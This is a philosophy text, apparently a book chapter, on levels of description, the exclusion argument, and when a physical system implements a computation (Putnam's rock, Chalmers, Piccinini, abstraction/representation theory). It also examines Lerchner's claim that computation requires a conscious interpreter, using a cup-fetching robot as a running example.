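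This casts little doubt on the case of computers, where engineers deliberately move the same program to new chips. But it shows that "the same state in a different material" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how finely to compare the states. A robot that matches outlines to templates and one that runs a neural network both locate cups, so they agree at Marr's top level, but they differ at his second level, the algorithm. Marr notes that different algorithms fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. For example, one robot might fail to locate a badly chipped mug that the other can find.

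### When a coarse description has its own dynamics

Coarse descriptions are easy to produce. Robertson and Wilson (2024) observe in *Levels of Explanation* that dropping decimal places from a measurement already gives a new level of description, but this adds no insight. A more demanding requirement is that the coarse states follow their own rule, so that the present coarse state is enough to determine the probabilities of the next one, whatever the fine detail.

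For systems that move between states at random, with chances that depend only on the present state, there is an exact condition. Group the fine states into blocks, and write *p(i, j)* for the probability of moving from fine state *i* to fine state *j*. The blocks have their own rule, whatever fine state the system starts in, exactly if any two states *i* and *i′* in the same block satisfy

Σ *p(i, j)* = Σ *p(i′, j)*

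for every block *J*, where each sum runs over the states *j* in *J*. In words, every state in a block must have the same total probability of moving into each block. Mathematicians call this *lumpability*.

Suppose the robot can keep its record of the cup in memory bank 1 (state a1) or bank 2 (state a2). These two states form block A, "record present". States b1 and b2, in which the record is missing, form block B. Once an hour the state may change, with these probabilities:

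| From | to a1 | to a2 | to b1 | to b2 | Total to A | Total to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| a2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| b1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| b2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The rows for a1 and a2 are quite different, but both give a probability of 0.3 for a move to B. Someone who knows only that the record is present can therefore say that it has a 0.3 probability of being gone in an hour. The probability that it is present in two hours is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61, and learning which bank holds it now would not change this.

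Suppose bank 2 is faulty, so that a1 moves to B with probability 0.1 and a2 with probability 0.5, and the record never switches banks. If the two banks are equally likely at the start, the chance of losing the record in the first hour is again 0.3, the average of the two. But a record that survives the hour is more likely to be in bank 1 than in bank 2, by odds of 0.45 to 0.25, so the chance of losing it in the second hour falls to about 0.24. In the third it is about 0.19. "Record present" no longer has a fixed chance of leading to "record missing". The chance depends on how long the record has been there, but only because that history carries information about which bank it is in.

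The example also shows why the condition is both sufficient and necessary for a coarse rule to hold from every starting point. If all the states in a block agree, any mixture of them gives the same average. If two of them disagree, the chance for that coarse state depends on which one the system starts in. A coarse rule can still hold for *some* starting points when the condition fails. If the robot moved the record to a random bank every hour, the odds would stay even and 0.3 would be right again. Laws about the temperature and pressure of a gas seem to rely on this kind of mixing, since collisions keep scrambling the molecules.

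An agent also receives inputs, so the condition must hold for each input separately. Digital chips come close to meeting it because engineers design their gates to treat all low-range voltages alike and all high-range voltages alike. This is consistent with Newell's remark that one cannot abstract a logic-level system from an arbitrary electronic circuit. Most groupings of such a circuit's voltages would fail the condition. Newell adds that real computers match their levels only approximately, and that errors at a lower level can produce behaviour that cannot be explained from the program. A grouping can meet the condition without being useful. Putting all four states into one block satisfies it perfectly, but predicts only that the robot will be in one of those four states.

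### The exclusion argument

A coarse state might obey a rule and still do no work. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made this case against people who, like Fodor, hold that mental states are physically realised but not reducible. Applied to the robot's record of the cup, which seems to make the arm move, his argument runs:

1. The record is not identical to the charges that realise it, since other charges could realise the same record.
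2. The record supervenes on the physical facts, so whenever it is present, some physical state realises it.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The charges, along with the rest of the circuit, are therefore enough to make the arm move.
4. An event with one sufficient cause does not have a second, distinct one at the same time, unless it is overdetermined, as when two bullets hit a man's heart at the same moment.
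5. The robot's movements are not overdetermined in this way every time it reaches for something.
6. So the record does not cause the arm to move.

The argument also applies when the record's supposed effect is another higher-level state, such as the plan FETCH(CUP). The plan exists only if some charges realise it, and earlier charges are enough to produce those. The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to minds, so it applies to the total in a cash register as much as to a belief. Kim preferred to avoid the conclusion by giving up premise 1 wherever a reduction is possible.

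Interventionists, following James Woodward, attack premise 4 with an account of causation on which one variable causes another if setting the first from outside would change the second. The arm reaches as before if the record is moved from bank 1 to bank 2, with both banks working, but stays still if the record is deleted. So the reaching depends on whether the record is present, not on which bank holds it. Stephen Yablo says that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with enough detail to account for it and no more. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's redness is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson triangle too.

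This reply has a technical problem. A clean test of the record seems to require holding everything else fixed, including the charges, but supervenience means the record cannot change while the charges stay the same. Woodward answers that an experimenter must hold other possible causes fixed, but not the states that realise the variable under test. This seems right, since an experimenter who heats a gas is not expected to keep every molecule moving as before.

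Kim could still object that he was asking what *produces* the movement, and that the charges alone produce it. The two sides partly mean different things by "cause". An engineer deciding what to change in order to change the robot's behaviour needs the interventionist sense, and in that sense the record is a cause, though it need not add any force to what the charges supply. The coarser variable does not always give the better explanation. When bank 2 is faulty and a record vanishes, "it was in bank 2" explains the loss better than "there was a record". Whether the record's being about a cup has any causal role is a further dispute.

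### Doubts about tidy levels

Kim and his critics both picture higher-level states as sitting directly above their physical realisers. Angela Potochnik, in a chapter of Robertson and Wilson's collection, thinks that scientific explanations are rarely related in this way. She agrees with Fodor that the other sciences will not reduce to physics, but says that the standard examples are artificial, since no scientists study the physics of wampum payments as a rival to economics. In real research, such as that on aggression, neuroscientists study pathways in the brain, geneticists study genes, and sociologists study social surroundings. Genes influence the brain without composing or realising it, and social surroundings are a further, separate influence. The explanations therefore concern different causes, rather than describing the same cause in more or less detail.

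She also denies that "higher" explanations are always more general. Generality comes from leaving details out, and two explanations can leave out different details, so neither is more general. Each vertical line joining a higher state to its realiser in philosophers' diagrams needs its own argument.

Her point applies to many questions about the robot. If it fails to fetch a cup, the reason may be a worn gripper, low sun in the camera, too few dark mugs in the training photographs, or an owner who moved the cup. These causes cannot be arranged in levels, and Newell would not try to do so, since his levels describe only the inside of a computer. He notes that a computer on board an aeroplane can be described in terms of bits and registers, but that this description does not extend to the aeroplane itself.

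Potochnik's demand for an argument is easy to meet for a computer's circuits, because engineers designed them so that particular voltages would realise particular bits, and they can check that the groupings hold. Nobody designed the vectors of a trained neural network to fall into blocks that correspond to concepts such as CUP, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether they do.

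## Implementation: when a physical process carries out a computation

In *Computational implementation*, Ritchie and Piccinini (2018) start from the common view that digital computers compute, minds perhaps do, and rocks do not. The difference is surprisingly hard to state. Engineers can check that a chip's voltages change as its program requires, but someone free to choose the descriptions can find matching changes in a rock. A commentary on The Brains Blog separates two questions: what distinguishes systems that compute from systems that don't, and when a system implements a particular computation. A theory may do well on one and badly on the other.

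### The simple mapping account

The simplest theory requires only a translation *f* from physical states to computational ones. Suppose a chip is in physical state *p*, which *f* translates as computational state *A*. The laws of physics take the chip from *p* to *p′*, and the rules of the program take *A* to *A′*. The chip has carried out this step of the program if *f(p′)* = *A′*.

| | Before | | After |
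|---|---|---|---|
| Computational state | A | → (program's rule) | A′ |
| Translation | ↑ f | | ↑ f |
| Physical state | p | → (laws of physics) | p′ |

You can get from *p* to the top right corner by letting the chip run and translating the result, or by translating first and working out the next step on paper. The diagram *commutes* if both routes give the same answer. To add one and two in binary, for example, an engineer sets one pair of memory cells to low-high and another pair to high-low, and reads low as 0 and high as 1. The output cells settle at high-high, which translates as 11, or three. On paper, 01 + 10 is also 11.

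*Computation in Context* (2024) calls this the simple mapping account. Its advantages are that it relies on a single well-understood mathematical notion and fits many kinds of computing model, but it places no restriction on *f*.

### The rock and the wall

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every *finite-state automaton*, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows each. He mainly discusses automata that receive no input.

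Take a rock on the kitchen windowsill from 12:00 to 12:04. Light and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Let r1 cover every state the rock is in during the first minute, r2 every state in the next minute, and so on up to r4. Now choose an automaton that switches back and forth between A and B. Call r1 and r3 "A" and r2 and r4 "B", and the rock has run A, B, A, B. Other labels turn the same four minutes into a run of a different machine:

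| Minute | Rock | Automaton with A→B, B→A | Automaton with A→B, B→C, C→B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | r1 | A | A |
| 12:01 | r2 | B | B |
| 12:02 | r3 | A | C |
| 12:03 | r4 | B | B |

The method also works for more than four steps or three states. The rock seems to pass the lumpability test, since during these minutes every state labelled A leads to a state labelled B. But the test checks whether a given grouping follows its own rule, and here somebody chose the grouping afterwards so that it would.

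Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. The wall has so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movement should match the steps of WordStar, an early word-processing program. He concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer who assigns it, and is not a physical property of anything.

If having a mind consists in running the right program, then on this account the rock has every mind that a program could produce. Putnam took his result to refute his own earlier theory of mental states. The result is awkward even for people with no theory of the mind, because describing a chip as running the planner would then not distinguish it from the rock.

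### Transitions that did not happen

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) objects that Putnam's labels describe only what the rock happened to do. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:02, the rock might have gone into a state with no label. A real implementation has to go from A to B reliably, however it came to be in A. Another obvious objection is that "r1 or r3" is not a natural state of a rock, but Chalmers does not rely on it because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support this objection.

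A physical system that implements an automaton must also be set up to make the right transitions in circumstances that never arise. Suppose the automaton has two further rules, C→D and D→C. The rock was never in a state labelled C, so nothing about it corresponds to these rules. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the example of a device that outputs 9 for 3 × 3, which counts as multiplying only if it would also have produced the right outputs for other inputs. The rock matches only a *trace*, the list of states from a single run. Chalmers compares this to a videotape of his life, which goes through the right sequence but could not have responded to anything different.

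He then shows that Putnam could repair the argument. Suppose we pair the kitchen clock with an oven knob, which stays wherever somebody sets it. We label successive minutes A, B, A, B when the knob is at 1, and label the same minutes C, D, C, D when it is at 2. The knob is in fact at 1 all morning, but if it had been at 2, the pair would have gone from C to D and back, as the automaton requires. The clock also runs reliably when it is cloudy. In general, any system that contains a clock and a dial implements every automaton without input. Many ordinary objects contain something that will serve as both.

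Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind or most of what computers do. Once a machine takes input, its labels must be right for every input it might have received. A clock with a dial does not meet this requirement, because it goes through the same states whatever anyone types. Adding a record of the inputs solves this problem. Suppose a device prints 0 in response to any number and keeps a paper tape of all the numbers it has received, while a program works out whether each number is prime and then prints 0 regardless. Each possible tape can be labelled with the state the program would be in after those inputs, so the labels change correctly whatever number comes next. With a dial added to cover any states that the tapes do not reach, the device implements the prime-testing program even though it never divides one number by another.

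Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but accepts it for automata of this kind. It would also mean that any two people who behave alike implement the same automata, provided each carries a dial and a video camera that records everything they perceive.

### States with separate parts

Chalmers's solution is the *combinatorial state automaton*. Each of its states has several components, each with its own value, and its rules give the next value of each component from the current values of the others. To implement one, a physical system must have a separate region for each component and must behave as the rules specify from every combination of values.

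A very small part of the cup robot's planner might have three such components. R is 1 if memory contains a record of the cup, O is 1 if an order is waiting, and M is 1 if the motor is on. One rule is that M will be 1 at the next step if and only if R and O are both 1 now. To implement this, the chip needs three separate places to hold the three values, and the place that holds M must follow the rule for all eight combinations of values. With thirty components, there would be over a billion combinations. A rock does not meet these requirements, because changing one part of it does not make the others follow the planner's rules.

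The paper-tape trick no longer works either. If each component kept its own tape, M's tape would record M's past values, but M's next value depends on R and O. Each component would therefore have to copy all three tapes at every step. The tapes would triple in length each time, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. Such a false implementation is logically possible, but it would soon be larger than the known universe. Chalmers still regards this possibility as a flaw in his definition. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves open how to define "uniform".

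His definition may also exclude too much. The robot's record of the cup can be in memory bank 1 or bank 2, and ordinary computers move data to wherever there is space, so a component often has no fixed region. But if we dropped the requirement of a fixed region altogether, "R is 1" could stand for any collection of total states of the system. The components would then be separate only in name, and the earlier tricks would work again. Chalmers thinks a looser form of independence could allow for data that moves, but he does not supply one. Brown, in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, objects that these automata are too powerful to be a good model of computing, because they can perform any computation in a single step. The rule for the next values can be as complicated as you like, so an automaton might go straight from a chess position to the best move. We would then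 learn nothing about the algorithm from its description.

Some of the triviality results therefore stand. Over a finite time, a rock goes through the trace of any automaton. A clock with a dial satisfies the conditions for every automaton without input, even when those conditions cover transitions that did not happen. Together, these results rule out the simple mapping account for anyone who wants "this system computes" to be informative. Theories with further conditions can avoid triviality, but their proponents must defend those conditions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) finds an even stronger triviality argument in recent work on neural networks.

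*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) relies only on the result about traces. If what a system experiences depends only on what actually happens in it, then a trace should be enough for whatever experience the computation is supposed to produce. Chalmers acknowledges a similar worry from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who asks how cutting an idle connection could alter anyone's experience. This is a serious difficulty for the theory that consciousness is computation, but not much of one for Chalmers's account of computation itself, because cutting idle connections can change what a device computes. For example, a calculator that can no longer handle any sum except 3 × 3 has stopped multiplying, even if 3 × 3 is the only sum anyone enters.

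One can also keep the simple mapping account and accept its consequences, as Schweizer does. In his view, implementing a computation is never an intrinsic property of a physical system. We ascribe computations to systems, and the ascription is indispensable in practice for hardware that people have designed and built to compute. This view is consistent with his doubts about intrinsic meaning, but it leaves unexplained why the ascription is useful. The explanation presumably involves the facts about reliability and separate parts that Chalmers included in his definition.

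### The mechanistic account

Gualtiero Piccinini agrees with Chalmers that arbitrary mappings make computation too easy to find. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), he thinks they lead towards *pancomputationalism*, the view that everything computes, and undermine the objectivity of implementation. He instead begins with mechanisms, meaning organised parts that have jobs, like the valves of a heart. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, discusses three elements of Piccinini's account: rules, medium-independence and teleological functions.

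A *teleological function* is what something is for. The heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping is its function. On Piccinini's account, a physical system computes if one of its functions is to process vehicles according to a rule, and the rule is *medium-independent*, meaning that it depends only on certain differences between the vehicles, whatever they are made of. An adding circuit could use water pressure instead of voltage, as long as its parts responded differently to high and low pressure. We can't replace stomach acid in this way, because digestion depends on the chemistry. This gives Piccinini an answer to Searle, who suspected that his stomach might count as processing information.

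Appealing to a system's purpose also explains mistakes. On the simple mapping account, a calculator that shows 54 for 7 × 8 perfectly implements some other function. If the calculator is for multiplying, it has made a mistake. The rock isn't for anything, so on this view it can't make mistakes and doesn't compute.

The account depends on functions, which also need explaining. If functions come from a designer's plans or from natural selection, a chip formed by accident would compute nothing, even if it was atom-for-atom identical to a factory-made one. If they come from what a part currently contributes to a larger system, the accidental chip can compute, but someone has to specify which larger systems count and what their goals are.

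Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, make a more general objection. They call the mechanistic account an important advance, but argue that the physical facts do not settle which physical differences count as different states, where the system ends or how its states map onto a computation, so someone still has to decide. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* grants that such choices are needed, but replies that every scientific account of a system requires some. This reply is fair about boundaries. A biologist also has to decide where the digestive system ends, and nobody infers that digestion depends on the observer. The reply is less convincing about the final mapping, from physical states to symbols such as 0 and 1, because digestion has no counterpart to it.

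### Computation as use

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, start from the mapping. Their *abstraction/representation theory* applies the commuting diagram to both physics and computing. A physicist who tests a theory of atoms works out on paper what an atom should do, observes what it does, and compares the two. The diagram only has to commute within a margin of error that suits the purpose. If the results differ by more than that, the physicist changes the theory, whereas an engineer building a calculator changes the device. Once the device is reliable, nobody needs to work out the answer on paper. Six friends who want to split a £50 bill press the keys for 50 ÷ 6, let the electronics run, and read the answer off the screen.

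Horsman and colleagues hold that a device computes when something uses it to predict the result of an abstract process, such as a division. This requires a well-tested theory of the device, a way to encode the problem in it and decode the result, and at least one basic operation that turns inputs into outputs. Together these must make the diagram commute.

The rock fails because we can't use it to predict what the automaton will do. To label r3, you must already know what state the automaton reaches at the third step. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes the related point that if the rock's mapping were good enough, the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on would also "implement" any program, with each number paired with a step of the run. But such a pairing is just a list of the steps, which somebody had to work out beforehand.

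Something must do the encoding and decoding, and Horsman and colleagues call it a *computational entity*. It need not be a person or be conscious, and whether there is one is a matter of fact. An observer can see, for example, that a student has entered a sum into a calculator and copied down the result. A cat that happens to walk across the right keys has not encoded a problem. A person can also be part of a computer without being its user, like the people who worked in teams on small pieces of a long calculation, or the man in Searle's Chinese room.

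On this theory, whether a process computes can depend on what happens afterwards. If the robot breaks down just after its chip has finished planning a reach, and no part of the robot or anyone else ever uses the result, then the chip has not computed, although it switched exactly as it does when the result is used. Horsman and colleagues accept such cases, and compare them to Egyptian hieroglyphs in the centuries when nobody could read them, which had the potential to communicate but did not. An engineer would more naturally say that the chip computed the plan and the result was lost.

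Later work counts many more things as users. In *When does a control system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026) treat a heater as the user of its thermostat, since the heater supplies a temperature and gets back the signal to switch on or off. They conclude that every control system computes to some degree, including thermostats made from a coil of two metals and the centrifugal governor, a pair of spinning balls that regulates the steam in an engine. Philosophers had used the governor as an example of a system that behaves intelligently without computing. A toaster on a timer, however, does not compute while it runs, because it never compares the toast with anything. On this account, Harnad's thermostat can be a computer without being a symbol system.

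If a heater can be a user, requiring a user excludes less than it first seemed to. Horsman and colleagues add that the heater is a proxy for the engineer who designed the system. They also count signalling in bacteria, which have no engineer, as computing. Both systems, unlike a rock, seem to have a part that design or evolution gave the function of informing another part, which brings the theory close to Piccinini's.

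### A gate with two readings

None of these conditions settles the case of a gate with two input wires and one output wire that is high only when both inputs are high. The gate has separate parts, responds reliably to every input, and does the job its designers built it for.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
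| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The third column is the table for AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. The last column is the table for OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. Most chips treat high as 1, but this is a convention.

The choice also affects whole circuits. The adding circuit from the start of the section turned 01 and 10 into 11, or 011 if we include the carry wire. If high voltage means 0 instead, the same voltages read 10, 01 and 100, so the circuit has taken two and one and produced four. Whatever numbers go in, a circuit that adds them on one reading adds them and then adds one more on the other.

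This indeterminacy is much smaller than the rock's. Even if each of the gate's three wires could have its own convention, the gate could compute only eight of the sixteen possible functions of two binary inputs. Some computers do use mixed conventions. Horsman and colleagues describe one, based on magnetic resonance, that encodes its inputs in the timing and phase of radio pulses and its output in the strength of a signal.

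Suppose the gate is in the robot's hand. Each input goes high when a finger touches the cup, and a high output starts the lift. According to abstraction/representation theory, the user determines which function the gate computes. An engineer who reads high as "touching" uses the gate as AND, to find out whether both fingers are in place. A technician who wires a warning light to come on when the output is low uses the gate as OR, to find out whether at least one finger has missed. If both use the gate at once, it computes both functions.

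The gate's *function* is to stop the robot from lifting a cup with one finger. We can use this function to tell when the gate has failed, but not to decide what to call the gate, because "lift only if both fingers touch" and "don't lift if either finger misses" are the same instruction.

Function can better determine which operation a gate performs when two readings group the voltages differently. Another gate might output above 5 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, below 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5 volts, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. This gate is AND if 1 means anything above 5 volts, and OR if 1 means anything above 2.5 volts. If the output goes to a robot's motor that starts only above 5 volts, the middle range has the same effect as a low voltage, so the gate works as AND. If the output also went to a lamp that lights at 2.5 volts, the gate would work as both AND and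 OR. Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation allow one system to implement several complex automata simultaneously. Chalmers accepts this, since one computer can run two programs at once.

Another proposal is the semantic view of computation, which Shagrir defends. It holds that what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent, which can depend on the system's environment. For example, high voltage in the robot's hand represents contact with a cup. This rules out many fanciful interpretations, but the simple gate can still be described in two ways, as computing AND for contacts or OR for misses. The semantic view also poses a problem for anyone who hopes to explain meaning by computation, because it presupposes meaning. Dewhurst defends the mechanistic account against Mark Sprevak's arguments that computation requires representation.

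The remaining possibility is to leave the matter unsettled. The gate has one pattern of switching, which people can describe as AND or as OR, just as they can describe a slope as going up or down. Müller takes much the same view of his logic-or-addition circuit. This seems right for the gate, since nothing about the robot depends on the name. It is harder to accept for anyone who holds that having a mind consists in computing one function and not another. Alexander Lerchner (2026) uses this kind of indeterminacy to argue that computation needs a conscious interpreter. Coelho Mollo, in *Against computational perspectivalism*, argues that an objective account is still possible.

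For the adding circuit, the surroundings matter more. Suppose the robot finds one cup on the counter and two on the table, and puts out three saucers. If high voltage is read as 1, the circuit's voltages stand for one, two and three, which are the numbers of cups and saucers. If high voltage is read as 0, they stand for two, one and four, but there are not four of anything. If the same circuit sat on a desk unattached to anything, there would be no cups or saucers to match either reading.

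## Whether computation needs a conscious interpreter

Lerchner (2026) argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that only a conscious being can settle what a circuit such as the adder computes. He concludes that computation depends on consciousness and so cannot produce it.

Consciousness here means experience, such as what it is like to see red or to be in pain. Lerchner argues against *computational functionalism*, the view that anything that runs the right computation has experiences, whatever it is made of. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes this view from functionalism in general, which holds that a mind depends on how a system is organised, whether or not that organisation is computational. A functionalist theory could require that organisation to include a metabolism, so Lerchner's argument does not apply to every version of functionalism.

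### From physics to symbols

The argument has seven steps:

1. Voltages and other physical quantities in a machine change continuously.
2. Some of them settle into stable states, but a stable state is not yet a symbol.
3. It becomes one only when an agent assigns it to a member of a finite alphabet, such as 0 and 1.
4. To do this, the agent needs concepts for the symbols to stand for.
5. Concepts come only from the agent's own experience.
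6. Computation is the manipulation of symbols, so it presupposes an agent with experiences.
7. Computation therefore cannot be what produces experience in the first place.

Lerchner calls this agent the *mapmaker*, because he regards a computation as a map that someone draws of a physical process. The abstraction fallacy is mistaking the map for the process. Computational functionalists think that physics gives rise to computation, and computation to consciousness. Lerchner thinks that physics gives rise to consciousness, and consciousness to concepts, and that only agents with concepts can set up computations.

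Steps 2 and 3 rely on a distinction between *discretisation* and *alphabetisation*. Discretisation is purely physical, as when a transistor settles at 5 volts and stays there. Alphabetisation is the further act of counting this state as a "1". Lerchner points out that a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event but changes nothing in the computation, because the mapmaker treats both voltages as the same symbol. He thinks neural networks need a mapmaker too. Their vectors may look continuous, but a chip stores each entry as one of a finite set of numbers. Even a clock with hands tells the time only to someone who reads a certain position of the hands as three o'clock.

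His main example is a device that steps through a series of stable voltages. Someone could read the series as a melody with one key, and as the same melody backwards, a stream of share prices, or noise with others. The laws of electricity determine the voltages but not which key to use.

Lerchner says that an agent can acquire the concept of red only by seeing many red things, filtering out their differences and keeping what the experiences have in common. A program that sorts pictures by colour also finds something that red patches have in common, but he says that this is only a dense region in a space of numbers, and that the program has no concept of red without an experience of red.

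### Sorting without an interpreter

The example of the two voltages supports Lerchner's opponents better than it supports him. The next gate responds to 2.0 and 2.1 volts in the same way, so the difference doesn't affect the computation. The gate would still respond this way if everyone forgot what it was for. The grouping of voltages is therefore a physical fact about the circuit, and the mapmaker contributes only the name "1".

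Shuqin Ma, a philosopher at Fudan University, and the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai develop this reply in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. They agree that the names of states are arbitrary, but point out that a researcher's choice of boundaries and quantities can be wrong. If a researcher treats two memory cells as independent when a wire joins them, she will predict that changing one won't affect the other, and an experiment will refute her. No experiment could refute her decision to call high voltage 0. Ma and Kanai hold that once researchers have made the testable choices, the system's own responses determine how finely to divide its states. Lerchner anticipates this kind of reply and says that anyone who identifies a state as a "readout" has already labelled it. Ma and Kanai answer that identifying a state by what it does is different from naming it.

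A companion paper contains a precise way to group states without naming them. Write *out(x, w)* for the output that a system would give if it started in state *x* and then received the series of inputs *w*. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, count *x* and *y* as the same state exactly if

*out(x, w)* = *out(y, w)* for every possible series *w*.

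The robot's record of the cup passes this test whether it is in memory bank 1 or bank 2, as long as both banks work, because the robot would respond the same way to any series of orders. The test uses no labels such as 0 or 1, but someone still has to specify what counts as an input and an output. It also does not distinguish a program that computes its answers from one that looks them up in a huge table. For consciousness, Kanai and Ma therefore extend the test to include the effects of interfering with parts inside the system.

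Considering interference also weakens the melody example, which involves only a single run. Briefly raising one voltage would change only one note if the device is playing back a recording, but it may change everything afterwards if the device is calculating each share price from the last. The device's responses can therefore rule out some readings, much as Chalmers's conditions do for Putnam's rock.

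Bishop and Nasuto describe a harder case. Someone runs a chess program but uses its output to set the colours of a strip of lamps, one for each square of the board. The program responds to any interference exactly as it would in a chess match, so no one can tell from experiments on the computer alone whether it is playing chess or lighting an art installation. A functionalist can leave that question open and say that experience depends on the pattern of causes that both uses share. Ma and Kanai compare this to a triangle, whose angles stay the same when someone swaps the names of the axes.

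The disagreement over step 3 is therefore partly about what "computation" means. If it means manipulating symbols that somebody has interpreted, the step is true by definition, and experience cannot consist in computation. But the pattern of causes in the chip doesn't need an interpreter, and the argument does not rule out that experience depends on that pattern. Ma and Kanai accept that some readers may not want to call their view computational.

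Bishop and Nasuto, who defend Lerchner, have two answers. First, they grant that voltages affect one another whether or not anyone is watching, but they say that "the right causal organisation" is a type many systems could share, so someone has to identify which systems belong to it. The same argument would apply to storms and living cells, which are also types with varied members, yet a cell can be alive without anyone classifying it. Second, they say that two systems with the same causal organisation could differ in whether anything matters to them, because only one has a metabolism to maintain. That may be true, but it is a claim about what consciousness requires, and Lerchner hoped to settle the question from the nature of computation alone.

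### The genetic code

If step 3 is right, there were no symbols before there were conscious beings. The philosopher Evan Thompson (1997) argues in *Symbol Grounding* that living cells are a counterexample. He was responding to Searle's claim, illustrated by the example of the wall, that physical shapes count as syntax only relative to an observer.

A cell makes a protein by joining amino acids in a chain, and groups of three chemical "letters" in its DNA specify which amino acid comes next. Thompson says that four features justify calling this a code:

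- It is almost universal. The group AAG specifies the amino acid lysine in bacteria and in humans.
- It is arbitrary. GGC specifies glycine, and a code that swapped the two would apparently work just as well.
- The groups can combine in a great many sequences.
- It is digital. Each group belongs to one of a finite number of types, and small physical differences between two copies of AAG do not matter.

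These features are close to what Harnad requires of symbols, and nobody outside the cell assigns them. The cell copies the DNA and builds proteins from it, which the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee describes as the cell reading and writing its own messages.

Thompson does not conclude that cells are computers. The code works only inside a metabolism that the proteins help to maintain, so a cell has no software separable from its hardware. "Coding" is shorthand for a long but very stable series of chemical events, and the finished chain folds into a working enzyme through chemistry that the code does not describe. He therefore doubts that a purely computational form of life is possible.

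Cells were sorting molecules into a small number of types long before there were biologists, which counts against one reply Lerchner could make, that the code is only a biologist's description of some chemistry. He could also reply that the cell is its own mapmaker, since he holds that an organism's metabolism divides its surroundings into discrete states. Then either bacteria have experiences or step 3 does not require an agent that has them. The example refutes the general claim that symbols need a conscious interpreter, but it doesn't show that the 0s and 1s of a chip, which people chose, are also independent of one.

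### Concepts and experience

Step 5 is also open to challenge. Alex Bogdan, in *Respectful Skepticism About Strong Impossibility Claims in The Abstraction Fallacy*, objects that Lerchner risks deciding the issue by definition. If having a genuine concept requires consciousness, then no unconscious machine has concepts, whatever it can do. But a robot that sorts cups from bowls has a concept of cups in a more modest sense, and it is not obvious that this requires experience. The robot could sort voltages into high and low in the same way. Lerchner himself says that an agent forms concepts by discarding what varies and keeping what is constant, which learning programs also do. He adds that the agent must have experiences, but gives little reason why.

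Another reply is that the mapmaker's own mind may be a computational process. A brain might compute, be conscious as a result, and then interpret the voltages in a chip. Lerchner considers this circular, because the brain's computation would also have needed an interpreter. But the reply is circular only if step 3 holds for brains. Trilobites existed without anyone to describe them, even though describing a fossil as a trilobite takes a mind. The reply therefore depends on the objections to step 3 and adds no independent reason to reject the argument.

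### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Lerchner also distinguishes *simulating* a process, which is manipulating symbols so that they track it, from *instantiating* it, which is reproducing the physical process itself. A computer that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose. A mechanical heart pumps blood but doesn't release the hormones a living heart does. He thinks that a computer that simulates a brain likewise produces no experience.

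A simulation of photosynthesis makes no glucose, but a laptop that simulates a pocket calculator really works out the sum. So it matters whether experience is more like glucose or more like a sum. Lerchner accuses functionalists of assuming that a mental state is information, and many do, but his own comparison with photosynthesis assumes that it is not.

Kanai and Ma argue that if experience depends only on causal organisation, including how a system's inner parts would respond to interference, then a simulation that has this organisation in its own physical workings has the same experiences. They do not claim that present computers have the right organisation. Anyone who denies that such a simulation is conscious has to say what it lacks. Defenders of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, argue that an ordinary computer can match another system's functions exactly and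 still lack the way that system's physical parts affect one another. Lerchner mentions metabolism and "thermodynamic" organisation but does not say exactly which processes experience needs.

Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because its voltage crosses a threshold (*vehicle causality*), not because something hurts (*content causality*), and that it would do the same if its symbols meant nothing. Like Kim's exclusion argument, this seems to apply to brains as well, since a nerve cell fires because of the voltage across its membrane. Lerchner avoids that result by holding that experiences *are* physical states, with physical effects. But a functionalist could also identify a machine's experiences with certain patterns of activity in its chip.

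### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers argues that experience depends on organisation and not on material. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a woman's neurons one by one with silicon chips, each of which receives and sends signals exactly as the old neuron did. Her behaviour never changes, and at every stage she says that the cup in front of her looks bright red. If silicon cannot support experience, hers must either fade gradually or vanish with one particular chip. Chalmers finds it implausible that her experience could fade while she functions and talks as before, and equally implausible that replacing a single neuron could end it. He concludes that her experience stays the same.

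Lerchner replies that a neuron not only passes on electrical signals but is also a living cell that takes part in the chemistry of the whole body. A chip that copies only the firing leaves out the rest. On his view, the loss of experience is not mysterious, because the surgeons have removed the physical basis it needed.

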